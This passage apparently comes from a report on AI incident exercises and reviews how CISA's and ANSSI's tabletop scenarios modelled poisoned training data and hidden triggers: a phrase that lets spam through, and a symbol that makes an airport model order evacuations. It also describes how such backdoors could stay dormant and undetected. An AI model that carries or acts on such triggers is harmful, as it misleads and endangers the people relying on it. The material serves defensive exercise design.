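Comparisons are more reliable than a single success rate. If one group of staff has full logs and another has only ninety days of them, and both search for the same planted behaviour, the difference in their results shows how much the missing logs hinder the search. Each group can do this only once, because its members then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a reason for using AI investigators, which can repeat a search as often as needed. But tests with AI investigators can't show whether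 the finance office knows whom to call at the supplier, or whether the supplier will let anyone examine the model.

A test is usually more informative when staff fail to find the planted behaviour. If they can't find it in two weeks, when they know what kind of behaviour to look for and have a clean copy for comparison, they are unlikely to find a similar backdoor during a normal working month when they have no reason to look. Success is weaker evidence, because staff who find an easy planted behaviour may still miss a real one.

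## How two published AI exercises handled hidden triggers

Two government agencies, CISA and ANSSI, have published tabletop exercises in which an attacker poisons an AI model's training data and a trigger later makes the model misbehave. CISA held its exercise in June 2024, and ANSSI held its own in February 2025. In CISA's scenario, about a week passes between the tampering and its discovery. ANSSI did not specify the interval in its scenario.

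### CISA's newly retrained spam filter

CISA held its exercise on 13 June 2024, according to *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. It lasted four hours and brought more than 50 specialists to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. Participants came from companies such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services, and agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency.

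The scenario is available through CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. An organisation has just retrained its spam filter on an open dataset that an attacker had poisoned, and the filter now lets through any email containing a specific phrase. The first symptoms appear on Day 4, the players learn the cause on Day 8, and the scenario continues to Day 64.

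The scenario includes a true backdoor, with a trigger that the attacker can send at any time, but almost no dwell time. If the organisation started using the retrained filter around Day 1, it discovered the compromise in about a week, which is half of Mandiant's overall median dwell time and shorter than SUNBURST's built-in wait. The 56 days after Day 8, seven-eighths of the scenario, come after the diagnosis.

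The short interval is defensible. An attacker who poisons a public dataset doesn't control when its users retrain their models, and the next round of training might weaken the backdoor, so waiting six months would be risky. The exercise was also mainly about cooperation. The objectives CISA lists concern information sharing, companies' response procedures and gaps in incident plans, and none of them requires players to find a compromise that is months old.

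Still, the short interval avoided several problems. Even an organisation that keeps logs for only thirty days would have had every relevant entry. The filter had also changed days before the trouble began, so it was the obvious thing to suspect. The previous version was only about a week out of date and probably still available.

A designer could create a long dwell time by moving a single event. For example, the organisation could retrain the filter on Day −180, and the attacker could send the first marked email shortly before Day 4. The later injects could stay almost the same, but the players' task would be quite different.

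| On Day 8 | Retrained around Day 1 | Retrained on Day −180 |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time at the organisation | About a week | 188 days |
| The retraining in logs kept for 90 days | Present | Deleted 90 days after the event |
| Recent change to suspect | The filter | None, unless something unrelated changed |
| Version from before the tampering | About a week out of date | Six months out of date, if anyone kept it |

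The control team would then have to explain why nobody had retrained the filter since then, and write a few records from the time of the retraining. This would take perhaps a day and give the players a history to investigate.

### Government players who missed the beginning

CISA's exercise did create hidden time on a small scale. The government players joined late, without having heard the first two modules, and had to learn from the companies what had already happened.

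This is realistic, because an agency usually hears about a company's incident only after the company has worked on it for a while. The control team also doesn't have to write a recollection for an actor to recite, as it would with a backdated inject, because the industry players remember the first two modules, including their mistakes. If a company describes a guess as a finding, the government players inherit the error, as they would in a real incident.

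The finance office could use the same method. Its purchasing staff could spend the first hour buying the invoice checker and then leave. The investigators could then start in November with only the buyers' notes, which would be as incomplete as the ones those staff normally write. The buyers would still remember everything, so the control team could rule that one of them has since left the city.

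Government players who arrived late missed the early modules, so they couldn't practise recognising the first symptoms. An agency that runs its own spam filter might have needed that practice more than practice in coordination.

### What became of the exercise

CISA used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. According to CISA, about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises that shaped it. The second, hosted by Scale AI, tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their own systems.

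Those operators resemble the finance office more than OpenAI does, so the second scenario might be more useful to a designer. But by September 2025 CISA had posted only the first. The series page also has no account of how the players performed, such as whether they suspected the dataset before they were told about it. The exercises may well have improved the playbook, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether the exercises tested detection.

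### An airport, a symbol and a phase called "concealed time"

ANSSI held its exercise on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, with 50 facilitators and observers, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), the review published that September. An annex, ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, gives 250 participants, probably because that figure includes the facilitators and observers. Each crisis room had both AI and cybersecurity specialists, and two facilitators, one from crisis management and one from AI security.

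The scenario involves a fictional supplier, NeuralForge, and two of its products. The first is Alfred, an open-source office assistant that summarises email and can send messages for its user. Attackers exploit a flaw in Alfred to steal a trading company's data and then blackmail the company. The second is a video-surveillance model at Northgate International Airport that looks for armed people, abandoned parcels and suspicious behaviour, and can order an evacuation without human approval.

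In the facilitators' briefing, ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), which has the same title as the review, a state attacker breaks into the supplier of the airport's model, moves through the supplier's network and poisons the training data. The airport then starts using the model. Later, the attacker hires people to hold up a symbol in front of the cameras. The symbol makes the model report armed people who aren't there, and the airport empties.

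The briefing's diagram labels the attacker's preparations "concealed time" and marks the later phases as taking place during the exercise. So ANSSI recognised that the scenario had a hidden past and told the facilitators about it. But neither the briefing nor the facilitators' script, ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, dates any of the preparations, so the attacker might have entered the supplier two months before the exercise or two years before it.

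Players can manage without those dates if they discuss only what they would do now, but they need them as soon as someone asks which earlier version of the model is safe, whether the same data went into other customers' models, or whether last autumn's unexplained alarm was part of the attack. Without the dates, a facilitator would have to invent an answer, and the facilitators running the same scenario in other rooms might invent different ones.

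A designer who reuses the ANSSI exercise could supply the missing dates with a few entries such as these, which are invented.

| Date | Event | What players could find |
|---|---|---|
| Day −300 | Attacker enters the supplier's network | A login record at the supplier |
| Day −240 | Attacker poisons the training data | A file-access record at the supplier |
| Day −180 | Airport starts using the model | Contract and acceptance tests |
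| Day −60 | Attacker tries the symbol once, at a quiet entrance | A false alarm in the duty log, but no footage if the airport deletes it after 30 days |
| Day 6 | Hired people show the symbol and the airport evacuates | Footage, alarms and the evacuation order |

If discovery comes on Day 6, these dates give a dwell time of 186 days at the airport and 306 at the supplier. The trial on Day −60 is modelled on the SolarWinds intrusion, in which the intruders tested their method before using it. It gives the players something worth finding in old records and shows them that the attack on the airport began well before the news about Alfred.

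### Five days in two hours

The facilitators' script lists two times for almost every inject, one in the scenario and one for the actual session. These are the entries that matter most for the airport, with scenario times as ANSSI printed them.

| Scenario clock | Room time | Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10.08 a.m. | 2.40 p.m. | A researcher reports the flaw in Alfred |
| Day 3, 10.30 a.m. | 3.35 p.m. | The supplier is reviewing all its other products |
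| Day 5, 10.00 a.m. | 4.00 p.m. | The airport denies using Alfred and praises its own surveillance model |
| Day 6, 4.30 p.m. | 4.15 p.m. | The surveillance team reports too many false alarms |
| Day 6, 12.30 a.m. | 4.25 p.m. | The system orders an evacuation |
| Day 6, 12.30 a.m. | 4.30 p.m. | Airport staff connect the evacuation with people waving symbols |
| Day 6, 1.30 p.m. | 4.40 p.m. | The supplier names a poisoned dataset as the cause |

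From the first entry to the last, a little over five days pass in two hours:

$$\frac{123.4 \text{ hours}}{2 \text{ hours}} \approx 62$$

Compressing time at 62 to 1 is fast enough for a data leak that gets worse every day, but far too slow for dormancy. Ten months would take about 117 hours, or nearly fifteen eight-hour days of play, so ANSSI had to put the preparations before the start.

The times for Day 6 are out of order. As written, the airport evacuates at half past midnight, the supplier explains why in the early afternoon, and the surveillance team complains about false alarms three hours later. This order can't be intended, because the evacuation inject describes "once again a false alarm", so there must have been earlier ones.

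The evacuation time of 12.30 a.m. should probably read 12.30 p.m. A French planner would normally write 12h30 for half past twelve in the afternoon, and could easily have added "a.m." instead of "p.m." in English. The script also has a journalist contacting the trading company at 12.30 a.m. on Day 4, which looks like the same mistake. The 4.30 p.m. entry is harder to correct, because it could belong to Day 5 or mean 4.30 a.m. on Day 6.

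The time chosen for the complaint changes what the airport's managers could have done. If it came on the afternoon of Day 5, they had 20 hours, including part of a working day, to take away the system's power to order evacuations. If it came before dawn on Day 6, they had eight hours, and the night shift might not have had the authority. The players had ten minutes in either case. The mistake probably did no harm during the exercise, but anyone who reuses the script to ask whether managers acted in time has to settle the time of the complaint first, as with the stray seven months in CISA's supplier package.

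The ANSSI exercise also leaves unclear who poisoned Alfred. In the briefing, opportunistic attackers exploit a flaw in Alfred, and only the airport's model is poisoned. In the script's last inject, however, the supplier says that Alfred's training data had been poisoned too, so that a certain sequence, hidden in white text in a phishing email, would activate it. Someone must then have poisoned Alfred before the exercise began, and the opportunists must have learned the sequence somehow. Perhaps the state attacker poisoned both models and the researcher's report revealed one sequence, or perhaps there were two poisoners. Either way, the concealed phase would need an extra entry, and players asked to say who was behind the theft would need to know which explanation was true.

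### The search that the supplier made unnecessary

The supplier identifies the poisoned dataset 15 minutes of room time after the evacuation and 25 minutes after the first complaint about false alarms, so the players never have to look for the cause.

This speed is partly believable. A symbol held up to a camera is a much easier trigger to find than a pattern in a reference number, because the camera records it, and strangers waving odd signs just before an evacuation would attract attention. The supplier had also been reviewing its other products since Day 3. But if 12.30 means lunchtime, tracing the fault to a particular dataset within about an hour of the evacuation would be remarkable, given how few entrants in the Jane Street contest found a trigger.

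The discussion questions also revealed the cause of the false alarms. When players hear about the alarms, they know only that a surveillance system is producing too many, but the accompanying question is how their monitoring would adapt to "a confirmed attack on your production models". The ANSSI review lists these questions among the contents of the players' guide, so players could learn from the question that the false alarms were an attack. A neutral question, such as what they would check first, would have left open the possibility of an ordinary fault, a dirty lens or a change in the lighting.

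The exercise missed another opportunity on Day 5. By then the players knew that the airport's supplier was checking all its products, and that the airport was proud of a system that could act on its own judgement. An airport in that position could reasonably have telephoned the supplier or required a human to approve evacuations until the review finished. ANSSI instead asks a general question about balancing AI's security benefits against privacy, bias and over-reliance. A good group might have gone on to discuss the evacuation order, but nothing required them to make a decision about it.

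Restoring the search would take little time. For example, the control team could give players a list of 60 false alarms with a still picture from each, 20 of which show the symbol. Players who looked at ten pictures chosen at random would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing the symbol at least twice, and two sightings are enough to make an attentive person suspicious. The control team could withhold the supplier's explanation until the debrief, or give it only if players ask the supplier about the symbol.

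ANSSI's stated aims for the exercise were to spread good practice, bring together two professions that don't cooperate enough, and explore how organisations share information. It could fairly answer that testing a search was not the purpose. Two hours of conversation may have been a sensible choice for 200 people who had mostly never worked together and had no common logs or tools. The format is a problem only if another organisation runs the same script and concludes that its staff can trace a backdoor.

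### What the participants concluded about traces

The participants drew their conclusions from discussion, not from watching anyone perform a task. The ANSSI review describes its recommendations as a summary that does not commit the participants or organisers. These conclusions are useful evidence of what worried experienced people.

Traces and auditability were among their main concerns. Because AI systems can be opaque, the review recommends planning from the design stage to keep records for later analysis, especially of the AI's decisions and of changes to the model. The ANSSI annex adds that traditional investigation methods may not work, and suggests examining a model's execution logs, its inputs and outputs, and, where possible, the model itself. Investigators of the invoice checker would likewise need its input, output and version.

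However, the review doesn't recommend how long to keep any of these records, which may be a result of the scenario. The concealed phase had no dates and the script supplied no logs, so nobody in the exercise asked for a log and was told it had been deleted. A group that learned the crucial footage had been deleted three days before they asked for it would probably have recommended how long to keep such records.

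The review also suggests keeping structured records of a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. This might help with an assistant such as Alfred, but it would do little for the airport, whose surveillance model may produce no such text. The footage would be the best evidence there.

Another recommendation is to monitor for unusual changes, including drift in the rate of false positives. This would help at the airport, where the backdoor makes the model raise false alarms. CISA's spam filter and the city's invoice checker instead approve something they should have stopped. Nobody receives an alert about an email that the filter let through, so the false-positive rate stays the same. A designer who wants a long hidden period should therefore choose a backdoor that suppresses real alarms, or one that raises false alarms if the players are meant to notice something early.

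Participants noticed how difficult it is to identify exactly which word, phrase or input sets off a flaw. The ANSSI annex describes this as an obstacle both to warning customers and to repairing the model. Participants also discussed the difficulty of telling an attack from a malfunction, which is harder with AI than with ordinary software, but the exercise script did both tasks for them.

As a first response, many participants favoured disconnecting the compromised system from the internet but leaving the power on, which limits the damage and preserves evidence. That is good advice when an intruder is controlling the computer, but with a backdoor in the weights, the disconnected airport system could still detect the symbol and order another evacuation. Somebody also has to remove its authority to order evacuations. The review recommends limiting automatic decisions in critical settings and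 having manual procedures ready.

Some of the suggested repairs look weaker. Because retraining is expensive, the ANSSI review mentions temporarily replacing the model or adjusting selected parameters instead. Replacement is safer, since the backdoor in Khilar's experiment survived a similar adjustment. The review also recommends testing a limited version of a system before full deployment, but this would catch the airport's backdoor only if someone happened to show the system the symbol.

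The annex contradicts itself on how much organisations need to change their crisis strategies for AI. It first reports that they need a significant overhaul, more than an adaptation, and then that they needn't rethink their strategies in depth and should add AI's particular risks to what they already have. Players in different rooms may have reached different conclusions. The second view is the one in the annex's summary, and it fits the exercise better because most of what the players had to do (isolate a system, tell the public, keep the airport running) would have been familiar from any cyberattack.

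### Exercises since late 2025

More recent public exercises have focused on other threats. Cyber Europe 2026 involved about 5,000 experts, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). Digital Watch describes ransomware attacks on transport authorities and ticketing services and exposed passenger data, but no compromised model. The exercise's after-action reports, which would give its findings, were still to come. In the energy sector, public accounts of GridEx VIII describe drones and military threats.

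Financial authorities are preparing for AI as the attacker's tool. Yong (2026) warns in *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that the most advanced models can find and exploit weaknesses on their own, which reduces the skill, time and money an attack requires. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, Colliander (2026) reports from Sweden in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) compares the planned scenarios to the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Officials had not announced a date by 17 October, according to *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026).

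No financial, energy or cyber authority is known to have published a dated timeline for an exercise with a compromised model in late 2025 or 2026, though one may have run such an exercise privately. Exercises about AI-driven attacks are unlikely to fill this gap because they have the opposite timing problem. The attack may move faster than people can meet to discuss it, and a two-hour session played in real time might be about right. A bank could do well in such an exercise without anyone checking what its payment model had approved months earlier.
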